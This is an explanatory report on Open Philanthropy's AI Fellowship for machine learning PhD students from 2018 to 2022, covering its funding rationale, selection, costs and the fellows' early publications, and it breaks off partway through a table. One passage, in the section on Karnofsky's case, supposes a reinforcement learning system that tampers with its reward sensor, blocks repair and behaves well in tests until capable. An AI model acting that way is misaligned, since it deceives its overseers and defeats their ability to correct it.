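# The Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship for machine learning PhD students, 2018–2022

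## What the fellowship was and the background to it

The Open Phil AI Fellowship paid PhD students in artificial intelligence and machine learning to do research on topics they chose. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, selected one class of fellows a year from 2018 to 2022. It covered each fellow's living stipend, tuition and fees, and provided an allowance for research costs. It selected 41 students, 30 of them at American universities and the rest in Britain, Switzerland, Germany and Canada. The fellowship amounts on Open Philanthropy's list of grants total about $8.7 million, and the list includes no class after 2022. An award could last five years, so a student who began a PhD in the autumn of 2022 could receive funding until 2027.

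Fellows could research any topic within AI and did not have to work on safety, according to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), a notice for graduate students in Santa Barbara. Open Philanthropy did ask for academic ability and an interest in the long-term effects of the technology. It was concerned with what it calls transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect is at least as large as that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. In its first announcement, *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018), Open Philanthropy wrote that such a change would most likely leave people much better off, but that it also saw significant risks. It filed the fellowship under its grants on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

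### The funder

Open Philanthropy mostly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, the couple were setting up their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011 when they asked GiveWell, an organization that looks for the most effective charities, for advice. The two groups began a joint project called GiveWell Labs, which could consider any cause, and renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. It separated from GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and shortened its name to Open Philanthropy in late 2019, after it chose the first two classes of fellows.

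Open Philanthropy announced its latest change of name, to Coefficient Giving, on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). By then it had directed more than $4 billion in grants and was raising growing sums from donors other than Good Ventures. It changed its name partly because outsiders still confused it with Good Ventures. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), Coefficient Giving concedes that the confusion was fair, because for most of its history its staff had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". All five classes of the fellowship date from that period.

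This arrangement is why Open Philanthropy wrote in its announcements that it "recommended" money for each class. Its staff investigated and chose, and someone else generally paid. The payer was probably Good Ventures, which lists fellowship classes among the grants on its own site, for instance in Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022). In one exception, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also funds work on AI risk, paid half the cost of five of the eleven fellows chosen in 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022).

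The program was small by its funder's standards. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, co-founder Holden Karnofsky put Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk at about $40 million for 2017, the year before the first class. OpenAI received $30 million of that in a single grant, and another $6.5 million went to technical safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Berkeley's AI research group and Percy Liang's lab at Stanford. All five classes of fellows, over all their years of study, cost a little more than a fifth of the 2017 total.

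Open Philanthropy was therefore already funding safety research by professors and institutes when it began to fund students. It sometimes funded both a professor and a student in the same lab. For example, Aditi Raghunathan, one of the first seven fellows, was Liang's student.

### How a machine learning PhD gets paid for

Doctoral students in computer science rarely pay for their own studies. In the United States, a department typically charges tuition for each student and pays the student a stipend, and both need a source of funding.

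A PhD student's funding usually comes through their advisor, who gets a grant from a government agency or a company and uses it to pay students to work on the project. The professor owes the sponsor results on the subject of the grant, so the student's thesis tends to grow out of that subject. A student whose advisor has no grant to spare can instead teach for the department, grading homework and running exercise classes. Teaching doesn't tie the student to a topic, but it takes time away from research. In Europe, many doctoral students hold a salaried post on a professor's project, but they often depend on the professor's funding in much the same way.

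An outside fellowship removes some of that dependence. A science agency, company or foundation chooses the student and provides the funding, which the student can generally keep after changing advisors. An advisor who no longer has to charge a student's time to a grant can more easily agree to a topic that no grant covers. The student also costs a professor little to take on, which makes it easier to switch advisors or add a second one from a different field. A research allowance gives the student a smaller freedom of the same kind, to travel to a workshop or buy equipment without having to justify the expense as part of someone else's project.

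This freedom is limited because the advisor still has to approve the thesis and provides much of the day-to-day guidance, the letters of recommendation and often the computing power. A student who works far outside the lab's expertise may get less of this support.

Some fellows also had outside money before Open Philanthropy chose them. Clare Lyle, of the 2020 class, was at Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar, and Lydia Liu, of the 2019 class, held a Microsoft fellowship. In *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, a 2021 call for applications posted to the Women in Machine Learning group, Asya Bergal welcomed students who already had funding if the program's mission and community appealed to them. The award probably gave such students less new freedom than it gave those who depended on an advisor's grant, and the company of the other fellows would have been a larger part of what they gained.

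### Why conference papers are the measure

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, of which the best known are NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018), ICML and ICLR. Each meets once a year, takes full-length papers, sends them to several reviewers and rejects most of them. A decision comes within months, whereas a journal can take a year or longer, by which time the field may have moved on. Universities and companies judge young researchers in the field by their accepted conference papers, much as those in most other sciences are judged by journal articles.

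Open Philanthropy's biographies of its fellows follow this custom. Those of Chris Maddison and Noam Brown, in the first class, mention their best paper awards at NIPS. A year later, *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019) mentioned Liu's and Max Simchowitz's best paper awards at ICML. None of the 41 biographies names a journal.

Conference papers are a usable record of how fellows spent their time, but acceptance is no evidence that the work made AI safer. Acceptance means that a few reviewers found a paper sound and new, and reviewers do not usually try to judge its effect on safety.

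### Five technical terms

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, engineers run it on a large set of examples, measure its errors with a formula called the loss, and gradually adjust the parameters to reduce the loss. In reinforcement learning, the model acts and receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Either way, training produces a model that does well on the examples or score the engineers used, but it may not do what they wanted. Much of the fellows' research is about this mismatch.

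On its program page, Open Philanthropy defined **AI alignment** as the task of building systems that "robustly try to do what their designers intended", including systems far more capable than the people who made them. For example, if a video site trains its recommendation system to maximize minutes watched, the system may end up recommending videos that keep tired people awake, which nobody at the company intended. Because the definition says "try", a system that pursues the right goal but makes a mistake is unreliable but not misaligned.

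An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In the standard formal version, the attacker starts from an input *x* that the model *f* classifies correctly and looks for a change *δ*, no bigger than a small bound *ε*, such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) is wrong. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign, which a human driver would ignore, can lead a car's camera software to read it as a different sign.

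**Distribution shift** occurs when a model is used in situations that differ from those it learned from, which are called its training distribution. For example, an app that identifies plants may do badly in winter if it learned from photographs of flowers in bloom. This can happen without an attacker, and the model may appear as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained model and why it produces a given answer. For example, a bank that refuses a mortgage because of a model's output would want to know whether that output depended on the applicant's income or postcode. Open Philanthropy hoped that a supervisor could also inspect the goal a system has learned and judge whether it would lead to good behaviour.

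In **reward learning**, a model learns its goal from people because nobody can write the goal down as a formula. Almost anyone can tell which of two rooms is tidier, for example, though few could define tidiness precisely. Researchers commonly collect many such comparisons and fit a reward function *r*, so that the probability of a person preferring option A to option B is 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))). Reinforcement learning then trains the model to score well on *r*.

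In reward learning, the fitted *r* is only an estimate, and a system that optimizes hard for it can find behaviour that scores well but that people would hate. The comparisons can also mislead, because people do not always choose what they want. Smitha Milli was already studying this second problem when Open Philanthropy selected her for the 2019 class.

The funder grouped most of these topics together. Its program page focused on alignment and divided much of the promising research into reward learning, reliability (including adversarial examples and distribution shift) and interpretability. The funder included reliability on the grounds that a system that fails on unfamiliar inputs may also learn the wrong objective from them, and that such failures do more damage as AI becomes more influential. It also encouraged applications on topics the page didn't list.

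### Sorting the fellows' papers

That scheme is too generous for finding out whether fellows took up the long-term risks of AI. Plenty of researchers study adversarial examples because they make a good mathematical problem, or because a company wants a better spam filter. The accounts of the five classes therefore sort papers by their stated aim:

- **Alignment work** states as its aim that present or future AI systems pursue what people intend, or do not cause catastrophe.
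- **Reliability and society work** deals with robustness, interpretability, fairness or social effects and does not state that aim.
- **General machine learning work** aims at better performance, efficiency or theory and belongs to neither of the other kinds.

Some fellows' biographies give a fair idea of which kind of paper they might write. Erik Jenner, of the 2022 class, wanted alignment techniques that could scale to arbitrarily powerful systems. Julius Adebayo, of the 2019 class, worked on privacy, bias and robustness in deployed systems, and Cody Coleman, of the 2020 class, on cutting the cost of producing state-of-the-art models. Other fellows' papers are harder to classify. Open Philanthropy said that Dan Hendrycks, also of the 2020 class, studied models' performance in unforeseen situations as one component of safe AI, so a robustness paper of his could be either of the first two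 kinds, depending on how its introduction frames the work.

This author, not Open Philanthropy or the fellows, sorted the papers, based on their abstracts and introductions. Another reader would classify some of them differently. The sorting also takes researchers at their word, which can mislead in both directions. Researchers can easily add a sentence about safety to an introduction, and one who worries a great deal about catastrophe may leave the subject out for fear of irritating reviewers. Still, this sorting will tend to count fewer alignment papers than the funder's scheme.

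Only papers first posted publicly after the month of the award count as output of the fellowship. Many fellows already had a substantial research record when they were chosen. Brown had built Libratus, the first AI to beat top human players at no-limit poker, and Adam Gleave was in the fifth year of his PhD when Open Philanthropy chose him in April 2022. Without a cut-off, the fellowship would get credit for research done before the award. A paper that went online in March and was presented at a conference in July therefore counts as earlier work if the award came in April. The rule still errs in the program's favour, because a paper posted in the June after a May award was probably almost finished before any of the money arrived.

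## Why fund strong machine learning students who had not yet chosen safety

Open Philanthropy chose fellows mainly for research ability, rather than reserving the fellowship for students who had already decided to work on AI safety. It hoped that some of the fellows would take up the subject. Its staff worked out most of the reasons for this approach between 2015 and 2017, before there was a first class.

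### Karnofsky's case for working on AI risk

Open Philanthropy picks its causes by importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little other people are doing about it) and tractability (whether more effort would achieve anything). In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky applied all three criteria to AI and announced that it would get more of the senior staff's time that year than any other cause.

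On importance, he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was only moderately confident in that figure, but much surer that the chance was at least 1%. He expected AI to do more good than harm, but he worried about misuse, for instance by an authoritarian government, and about accidents in which a very capable system pursues a badly specified goal. He didn't think a catastrophic accident was likely. He argued from expected value (the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability) that the stakes were high enough to make up for a 90% chance that none of this would matter within 20 years.

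Karnofsky's argument about neglectedness leads most directly to the fellowship. Machine learning was already a large field with plenty of corporate money, but only a few organizations worked on reducing its risks, and he saw few experienced machine learning researchers among their staff. He wanted the field's top researchers to lead the work on risk as well, but thought their profession gave them little incentive to do so.

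Karnofsky had some evidence that machine learning researchers might be willing to work on safety. In 2015 Open Philanthropy helped to fund a call for research proposals from the Future of Life Institute, and many strong academics applied. In early 2016 his staff asked to talk with 35 AI researchers, making a particular effort to include skeptics, and 25 agreed. Most of them had spent little time thinking about the risks but seemed broadly supportive of what Open Philanthropy wanted to do. These conversations probably overstate the support, since researchers have reason to be polite to a funder and a few prominent people whom Karnofsky suspected of being very skeptical declined to talk. Still, it is easier to recruit researchers who have not thought much about the risks than those who have already dismissed them.

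Karnofsky's biggest reservation was tractability. Transformative AI might be more than a hundred years away, and engineers might build it with methods that made current safety research irrelevant. He had come to put less weight on this, partly because he cared most about the case where AI arrived within 20 years, when current research would be more likely to still apply. He had also heard about technical problems that people could start on immediately. For example, a reinforcement learning system that can act in the outside world might get the most reward by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward and then stopping anyone from repairing it. The system might behave well in every test and do this only once it was capable enough. A PhD student could try to design a system without this incentive.

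Even if none of this research proved useful, Karnofsky thought it would help to have more people with strong technical backgrounds thinking about the risks. A funder that mainly wants a group of such experts to exist in 15 years can choose students for their ability and leave the topics to them. Karnofsky listed fellowships under "pipeline building", by which he meant increasing the number of people who know machine learning deeply and also understand the issues around its risks. People can learn these things in either order, so funding uncommitted students makes the most sense if it is easier to interest a good machine learning researcher in risk than to train someone already worried about risk to be a good researcher.

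Open Philanthropy also looked for precedents. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Luke Muehlhauser (2017) investigated how philanthropists had tried to build young fields and movements, including bioethics, American geriatrics and cryonics. In a summary that Open Philanthropy published, he concluded that the obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships and professorships, often work. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because he studied some cases in much less depth than others and it is hard to tell how much any one method contributed to a field's growth. His conclusion also doesn't address who should get the fellowships.

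### Dewey's plan for building the field

In a 2017 talk, Daniel Dewey, the program officer in charge of Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, compared two possible futures. In one, transformative AI comes as a surprise and hardly anyone has spent a career thinking about it. In the other, professionals have worked on the problem and criticized each other's ideas for years. He thought the second was much more likely to turn out well, so his plan was field-building, or funding people, places and meetings to grow a research field rather than to get a particular result.

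Field-building also gave Open Philanthropy something to measure. A funder can't see what would have happened without a particular grant, but it can track how many people work in a field and how good they are. For the fellowship, this measure is only useful if it accounts for what people work on, because a fellow who accepts money intended to reduce AI risk and continues working on faster image search has not joined the field of AI safety.

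Dewey put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%. He gave a year because Open Philanthropy had said "20 years" in 2016 and he didn't want the date to get later every time someone repeated it. A major test he applied to potential grants was whether the project would be useful if artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI that can do roughly anything a human can, arrived within about 20 years.

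He was much clearer about how to build a technical field than a policy one. To advise governments and companies on AI, people would need to know about geopolitics, the history of technology and machine learning, and he knew of no academic discipline that combined these. But he thought academic machine learning already had people with the right skills for alignment research, so Open Philanthropy had to persuade some of them to work on different problems rather than train a new profession.

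According to Dewey, the difficulty was "all these different chickens and eggs". A research field needs professors who can supervise students, students who want to work on its problems, and workshops where people can discuss which questions matter. Each is hard to get without the others. A student curious about reward learning may not find an advisor who knows anything about it. A professor has little reason to move into a subject that no students ask about and no conference has a session on. Workshops are difficult to organize when hardly anyone has results to present. A funder can help by paying for all three at about the same time.

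Open Philanthropy had already made large grants to Stuart Russell and his colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and to Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal, and had held a workshop where it asked academics to give talks on alignment. Dewey was pleased with how quickly the academics took to the subject, often by approaching their existing research from a new angle. Everyone he described as attending either had a grant or might get one, so their enthusiasm is not strong evidence about the rest of the field. Students had so far received support mainly through their professors, but the fellowship would pay them directly.

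Dewey thought funding PhD students was among the best ways to prepare for a technology that could arrive within 20 years, even though the degree takes about five. The students already had many of the necessary skills and could start thinking about alignment right away. A student who began in 2018 and finished in 2023 would have 13 years to work before 2036, in addition to any research done during the degree. This argument gets weaker as the expected date gets closer. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* said that many researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade, and a PhD begun that year would take up about half of that time.

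Dewey also expected PhD students to produce a lot of the best research and ideas, because they would start early and have time to explore many approaches. He admitted that people he talked to disagreed widely about how hard alignment would be, and that some thought companies would solve it in the ordinary course of making AI useful. If so, he said, the worst outcome would be a field that the world turned out not to need so badly. That assessment leaves out what else the money and the students' time could have achieved. He was optimistic about the fellowship, but Open Philanthropy had never offered one to PhD students before, and he warned that it would be "experimental and iterative".

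### Able students or committed students

Karnofsky said he wanted junior researchers to realize that they could make a whole career out of safety and to ask themselves why they shouldn't start now. He was speaking in Wiblin and Harris's *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (2018), a podcast interview that came out while Open Philanthropy was choosing the first class of fellows.

In the same interview he said that the best default was to fund someone "already great, already quite aligned with what we're trying to do" and attach few conditions. The fellowship followed this approach but was less strict about whether people were already aligned. He also admired the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which picks outstanding scientists and funds them for a set amount. The institute wants good basic science, so it can count almost any important discovery as a success. But Open Philanthropy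 wanted to reduce the risks of AI, and a fellow could do excellent research that had nothing to do with those risks.

Catherine Olsson, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI grants, confirmed on the Effective Altruism Forum that the fellows were "mostly not early-career 'AI safety' researchers". An anonymous poster replied that the justification for funding them must then be quite different from the one for funding safety students. That seems right, because the funder is paying for a chance that an uncommitted student will take up safety research, whereas a safety student already wants to do it.

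Open Philanthropy funded both students who had not yet chosen safety and students already committed to it. Apart from the fellowship, it recommended about $159,000 in scholarships in 2018 for two AI researchers, to cover two years of tuition, fees, living costs and travel, or roughly $40,000 a year each. It described the scholarships as part of an effort to grow technical AI safety by supporting "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers", which roughly means capable people who share the funder's priorities. Other funders have also chosen committed students. The Future of Life Institute's *Fellowships* page describes support since 2021 for PhD students and postdocs who work on existential safety, which means preventing catastrophes that humanity would not recover from. The institute is taking no applications in the fall of 2026 while it reassesses the program.

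Which kind of student is the better use of an award? A simple formula helps to separate the considerations:

gain = *q* × (*p*1 − *p*0)

Here *q* is the quality of the student's research, *p*1 is the chance that they do safety work if they get the award, and *p*0 is the chance that they do it without the award. The difference between *p*1 and *p*0 is the award's counterfactual effect. The numbers below are illustrative, with a star's research assumed to be worth three times as much as a typical committed student's.

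| Student | *q* | *p*0 | *p*1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommitted star | 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Committed student with other good options for funding | 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Committed student who would probably have to give up | 1 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

The star will probably never work on safety, even with the award, but is still a much better choice than a committed student who would have managed without it. A committed student who would otherwise have to take an unrelated job is a slightly better choice than the star. The two are equally good choices when 0.95 − *p*0 = 0.60, or *p*0 = 0.35. So the case for funding uncommitted students depends partly on how easily committed ones can find money elsewhere.

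It depends even more on whether the award changes the star's mind. If the award raises the chance that the star works on safety from 10% to only 15%, the gain falls to 0.15, the same as for the committed student with other options. If the award doesn't change that chance, the gain is zero, however brilliant the student is. Open Philanthropy could judge *q* from papers and letters of recommendation, but it could not directly observe *p*0 or *p*1. Funding some students of each kind is a reasonable response to that uncertainty.

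The formula omits a student's influence on other people, which could be the best reason to prefer stars. Karnofsky wanted respected machine learning researchers to take safety seriously, and a star who works on it can make it easier for colleagues to do so too. Some will become professors and supervise students, which would also ease the shortage that Dewey described. The formula also omits cost, so it only compares students fairly when their awards are about the same size.

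### Objections to the bet

The most obvious worry is that a fellow who is free to work on anything may continue with whatever their advisor, reviewers and future employers reward. These people influence a student's work throughout the PhD, whereas Open Philanthropy planned to bring its fellows together once or twice a year.

But Open Philanthropy had good reasons not to assign topics. It wasn't sure which problems mattered, and Karnofsky had warned in his essay that pushing particular lines of research without the support of leading researchers could make people take the subject less seriously. On its program page, Open Philanthropy wrote that it strongly expected fellows to find relevant work very different from the papers listed there. When it announced the first class, it gave fellows "a broad mandate" to work out which research would be most valuable, and said it wanted to build a community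 with a culture of trust and debate. On this view, fellows who talk to each other and to safety researchers will choose better topics than a grantmaker could.

I find this a convincing argument against assigning topics, but it gives little reason to expect fellows to choose safety. A funder can also let students choose freely within AI safety, which avoids most of the drift without assigning specific topics. But this would have put off some of the uncommitted students whom Open Philanthropy most wanted to reach. The fellows' publications would show whether their topics did shift.

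Another objection is that the fellowship could speed up AI. Some fellows would use their freedom to build more capable systems, and if safety research needs time to catch up, a program meant to reduce risk could increase it. When an audience member asked Dewey about slowing AI down, he doubted that it made sense to think of safety and capabilities as two separate technologies in a race. In his experience, much safety research needs fairly capable systems. He spoke warmly of reward-learning research by OpenAI and DeepMind. Karnofsky also cited this research, mentioning that people had taught a system to do a backflip. The experiment would not have worked without a system that was already good at learning.

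This reply also shows how hard it is to confine the benefits of safety research to safety. Companies later turned language models into popular chatbots using much the same method that Dewey considered promising for alignment, which helped make AI more commercially useful.

The better reply is that most of the fellows would have done machine learning research anyway. The star student in the example had a 90% chance of working on something other than safety without the award and a 70% chance with it. The award therefore reduces the expected amount of such work unless it also raises the student's productivity by about 29% (0.9 divided by 0.7) or more, for instance by freeing them from teaching. But if the award never changes anyone's topic, any extra productivity goes mostly into the research that critics are worried about. The extra research would be small next to the output of a field with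 heavy corporate funding, but it would still be a drawback with little benefit to offset it.

Finally, students might claim to care about the long-term effects of AI to get the money. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call invited applications from students who wanted to focus on how AI will change the world in the long run, and any applicant could say that they did. Karnofsky knew that people tell funders what they want to hear. He told Wiblin and Harris the old joke that philanthropists never tell a bad joke, because everyone around them laughs regardless, and said that many people never believe him when he asks for criticism.

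Strong students have less need to feign interest in safety because they can usually get funding elsewhere, but that also makes the award less likely to change what they work on. Some who exaggerate their interest may develop a real one after meeting people who care about the subject. Open Philanthropy could have required a record of safety research as proof of interest, but this would have excluded nearly all the students who hadn't yet chosen safety, along with most of those who were pretending.

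## The award, the selection and the cost

Each fellow received a $40,000 annual stipend and $10,000 a year for travel, equipment and other research expenses, and had tuition and fees paid in full. Open Philanthropy offered these terms in its October 2021 call, and UCSB GradPost had reported the same amounts a year earlier. Rutgers University's GradFund, an office that helps students find fellowships, also lists them, with a deadline of 25 October 2019, so the offer probably stayed the same for the last three classes.

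According to GradPost, the fellowship funded students from the year of selection to the end of the fifth year of their PhD, so someone selected near the end of their second year could expect about three more years of support. In the 2021 call, Open Philanthropy instead offered up to five years of support, with possible renewal, but didn't explain how fellows could qualify for renewal. The difference mattered most to students close to finishing, such as Gleave, who was already in his fifth year and would have had only a few months of funding left under the 2020 terms.

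Full-time PhD students in any country could apply, whatever their topic within AI and whether or not they had other funding. The 2021 call also invited students who had not yet started a PhD, and some earlier fellows had won the award at that stage. Judging by the biographies, only six of the 41 fellows won before starting a PhD. Most of the others already had an advisor and a line of research.

The last three classes of fellows applied in October and won their awards in April or May. New PhD students in the United States also choose a university in spring, so an incoming fellow could take the money into account when choosing an advisor. A third-year student with half a thesis written had much less room to change direction in response to the award.

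### What Open Philanthropy looked for

When Open Philanthropy announced the first class, it gave four selection criteria: "academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning", and an interest in AI's "long-term, large-scale impacts" as "a central focus" of the student's research. It repeated these criteria word for word in all four later announcements, so the wording doesn't show whether its priorities changed between 2018 and 2022.

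The calls for applications differed slightly. In 2020, GradPost listed only three criteria, leaving out careful reasoning, and worded the last one as an interest in "increasing the probability of positive outcomes from transformative AI". In a short 2021 notice, Open Philanthropy addressed students who wanted to make AI's long-term, large-scale impacts "a focus of their work", rather than a central focus of their research. It did not mention the other three criteria but presumably still used them.

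Some of these differences may be accidental. GradPost was passing on someone else's call and got at least one detail wrong: it gave the deadline as Thursday, October 26, but October 26, 2020 was a Monday. It may have dropped careful reasoning to save space.

The last criterion differed between the 2020 wording and the announcements. Under the 2020 wording, students had to want transformative AI to go well but didn't need a plan to research it, so they could qualify while writing a thesis on something unrelated. The announcements did mention research, but students only needed an interest in making AI's impacts a central focus of their work. They could meet this criterion before doing any relevant research, which suited a program for students who had not yet chosen to work on safety.

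None of the three versions of the criterion mentions safety, alignment or risk. "Impacts" can be good or bad, so an applicant who cared mostly about the good ones could meet the criterion, even though the program was part of the funder's work on potential risks. For example, Jared Quincy Davis's biography on Open Philanthropy's page for the 2021 class describes him as motivated by AI's potential to speed up technological progress.

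### How it chose

The public record contains little about the selection process. In 2021, applications were due on 29 October and letters of recommendation a week later. The calls for applications and the five class announcements do not describe any essays, name the judges or mention interviews. Open Philanthropy also did not explain in them how it weighed the criteria, for instance whether it would choose an outstanding researcher with a mild interest in AI's long-term effects over a good one with a strong interest.

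The professors who wrote the letters could describe a student's research ability in detail, but some may not have known whether the student thought about transformative AI. Open Philanthropy would have had to judge that more from what applicants wrote or said about themselves.

According to Open Philanthropy, Dewey was the grant investigator, the staff member responsible for looking into a grant, for the classes of 2018, 2019 and 2021, and shared the role with Catherine Olsson in 2020. The investigators reviewed the announcements for these four classes but did not write them. Asya Bergal, another staff member, posted the call that led to the 2022 class. She may also have helped to choose that class, but Open Philanthropy named no investigator for it.

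These three probably had help, given the number of applications. Reading the 397 for the 2021 class once, at half an hour each, would have taken one person about five working weeks.

### What the broad mandate allowed

Fellows had a "broad mandate" to do whatever they thought would most improve the outcomes of AI progress. They could switch to alignment, move to another subject halfway through the PhD, or continue their existing research if they thought it was the most useful thing they could do.

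The fellows came from varied research backgrounds. Jon Gauthier, of the 2018 class, was in a department of brain and cognitive sciences, where he built computational models of how people acquire language. Stanislav Fort, of the 2020 class, worked on the science of deep learning but also applied machine learning to X-ray astrophysics and quantum computing. Neither had to give up these interests to accept the fellowship.

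The mandate also covered more than research. Ruth Fong, another 2018 fellow, studied how to make neural networks easier to understand. She said in the University of Oxford's *DPhil student Ruth Fong selected as AI Fellow* that she also hoped to reduce AI's risks by encouraging diversity among its developers, because a wider range of people would notice more preventable harms.

In its calls and announcements, Open Philanthropy did not ask fellows to get a topic approved, report on their progress or publish anything about the long-term effects of AI, though the fellows' agreements may have contained unadvertised conditions. Open Philanthropy relied on fellows to consider which research matters and act on their conclusions, but a fellow who never did so would not have broken the published terms.

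The gatherings planned for once or twice a year were therefore the part of the award most likely to influence what fellows worked on, because fellows would learn about each other's research and meet other researchers with similar interests. Open Philanthropy still promised the gatherings in May 2020, when the pandemic had stopped most travel, but didn't mention them in its 2022 announcement. It said that year that it still wanted to foster a community, so the omission doesn't show that the gatherings had ended. The earlier announcements don't confirm that they took place as planned.

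### Applicants, fellows and money

The table combines figures from the class announcements, Open Philanthropy's grants list, and the Good Ventures website, which gives different numbers for 2021. The acceptance rates and amounts per fellow are calculated from the other columns.

| Class | Award date | Applicants | Fellows | Amount | Acceptance rate | Amount per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
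| 2018 | May 2018 | more than 180 | 7 | $1,245,000 | under 3.9% | $178,000 |
| 2019 | May 2019 | more than 175 | 8 | $2,325,000 | under 4.6% | $291,000 |
| 2020 | May 2020 | more than 380 | 10 | $2,300,000 | under 2.7% | $230,000 |
| 2021 | April 2021 | 397 | 4 or 5 | $1,000,000 or $1,300,000 | 1.0% or 1.3% | $250,000 or $260,000 |
| 2022 | April 2022 | not stated | 11 | $1,840,000 | unknown | $167,000 |

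The program received more than 1,130 applications for the 30 places in its first four classes, an acceptance rate of under 2.7%. The number of applicants more than doubled between 2019 and 2020. The low acceptance rate is only weak evidence that the fellows were exceptional, because it also depends on how many people with little chance applied. The fellowship offered several years of funding with few conditions, so any machine learning PhD student had a reason to apply.

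Open Philanthropy chose its smallest class in 2021, from the largest applicant pool it reported. It may have found few applicants that year who met all its criteria, or it may have lacked the staff to run a larger program. Money is unlikely to have been the reason. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, which does not mention the fellowship, put the organization's grants for 2018 at well over $100 million, so the first class cost roughly 1% of a year's giving.

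### Why some classes cost more per head

The stipend and research allowance came to $50,000 a year for everyone, so the cost of a fellow depended mainly on two things:

cost = *y* × ($50,000 + *t*)

Here *y* is the number of years of support and *t* is the yearly bill for tuition and fees. An incoming student with five years ahead and tuition of $30,000 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, would cost $400,000. A student with two years left at a university that charges $2,000 a year would cost $104,000. The cheaper award isn't necessarily better value, since it pays for fewer years in which the fellow's research might change.

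The 2019 class was the most expensive per fellow. Open Philanthropy listed seven of the eight fellows at MIT, Stanford or Berkeley, and at least four were in the first two years of a PhD or about to begin one. If the terms were the same as in later calls, five full years of stipend and research money would come to $250,000. The average award was about $41,000 more, so tuition must have made up at least that much, and more if some fellows had fewer than five years left.

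In 2018, by contrast, three of the seven fellows were at Oxford or ETH Zurich, where doctorates are usually shorter than in the United States. Others, such as Brown, were well into their studies. The average award that year would have covered about three and a half years of stipend and research money, leaving nothing for tuition.

The 2022 figure is low partly because the Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five fellows. From the wording, the $1.84 million appears to be only Open Philanthropy's share, though this isn't certain. If so, Open Philanthropy paid for the equivalent of eight and a half fellows at about $216,000 each, close to the average of $212,000 for all 41 fellows based on its figures. The 2022 figure may also be lower because five of the eleven fellows were at European universities and Gleave was near the end of his PhD.

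Other funding could also have lowered the cost of some fellowships. For example, Fong thanked the Rhodes Trust for its support, and Chris Maddison was a research scientist at DeepMind while a student. Open Philanthropy did not state whether it paid less to fellows with other income.

### Conflicts in the record

The largest discrepancy in the sources is for the 2021 class. Open Philanthropy's announcement lists a total of $1,000,000 for four researchers but includes biographies of five, Collin Burns, Jared Quincy Davis, Jesse Mu, Meena Jagadeesan and Tan Zhi-Xuan. Good Ventures lists $1,300,000 for five. The $300,000 difference is about the cost of one fellow, so probably only the larger total includes the fifth.

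Open Philanthropy may have added a fifth fellow late and forgotten to update the number in the text above the biographies, or it may have started with five, lost one and changed the number without removing the biography. The count of 41 fellows includes all five because Open Philanthropy presents each of them as a member of the class.

A smaller conflict in the 2018 figures may help explain the one in 2021. Good Ventures lists the 2018 class at $1,135,000, $110,000 less than Open Philanthropy does. Oxford's notice about Fong, which uses the program's early name, the AI Fellows Program, also gives about $1.1 million. The lower figure is therefore probably the original estimate, which Open Philanthropy later raised on its own site but not on Good Ventures'. If the same thing happened in 2021, the figure of five fellows is the older one and somebody dropped out. One precedent is weak evidence,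 though, and the two sites agree for 2019, 2020 and 2022.

Open Philanthropy described the five fellows it co-funded in 2022 as Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellows, after the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. "Postdoctoral" is almost certainly a mistake, since all five were PhD students or about to start a PhD. The Future of Life Institute also has a PhD fellowship in Buterin's name, with almost the same terms as Open Philanthropy's, including the $10,000 research fund.

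The five classes cost about $8.7 million, or $9.0 million with the higher figure for 2021. Both totals are estimates of future spending, which Open Philanthropy warned could change with tuition and exchange rates. A fellow who left a PhD early would presumably have cost less than planned. Cassidy Laidlaw, of the 2022 class, deferred his fellowship until 2023, so some of the spending started later than the award dates suggest. The totals cover only support for the fellows and exclude staff time and probably the gatherings.

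## The 2018 and 2019 classes and what they published

Open Philanthropy chose seven fellows in 2018 and eight in 2019, and most of them kept working on subjects they were already studying. Judging by one main paper each, about half worked on the reliability of models or their effects on society, and about half on general machine learning. Only one of the fifteen papers counts as alignment work, and it is a borderline case.

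The topics in the table come from the biographies in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* and *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*. Most fellows wrote many papers, so a single paper is only a rough guide to a fellow's work.

| Fellow | Class | University | Topic when chosen | A main paper after the award | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aditi Raghunathan | 2018 | Stanford | Provably reliable and fair models | Proving that a classifier resists small changes (Nov 2018) | Reliability and society |
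| Chris Maddison | 2018 | Oxford | Tools for inference and optimization | New optimization methods (Sep 2018) | General |
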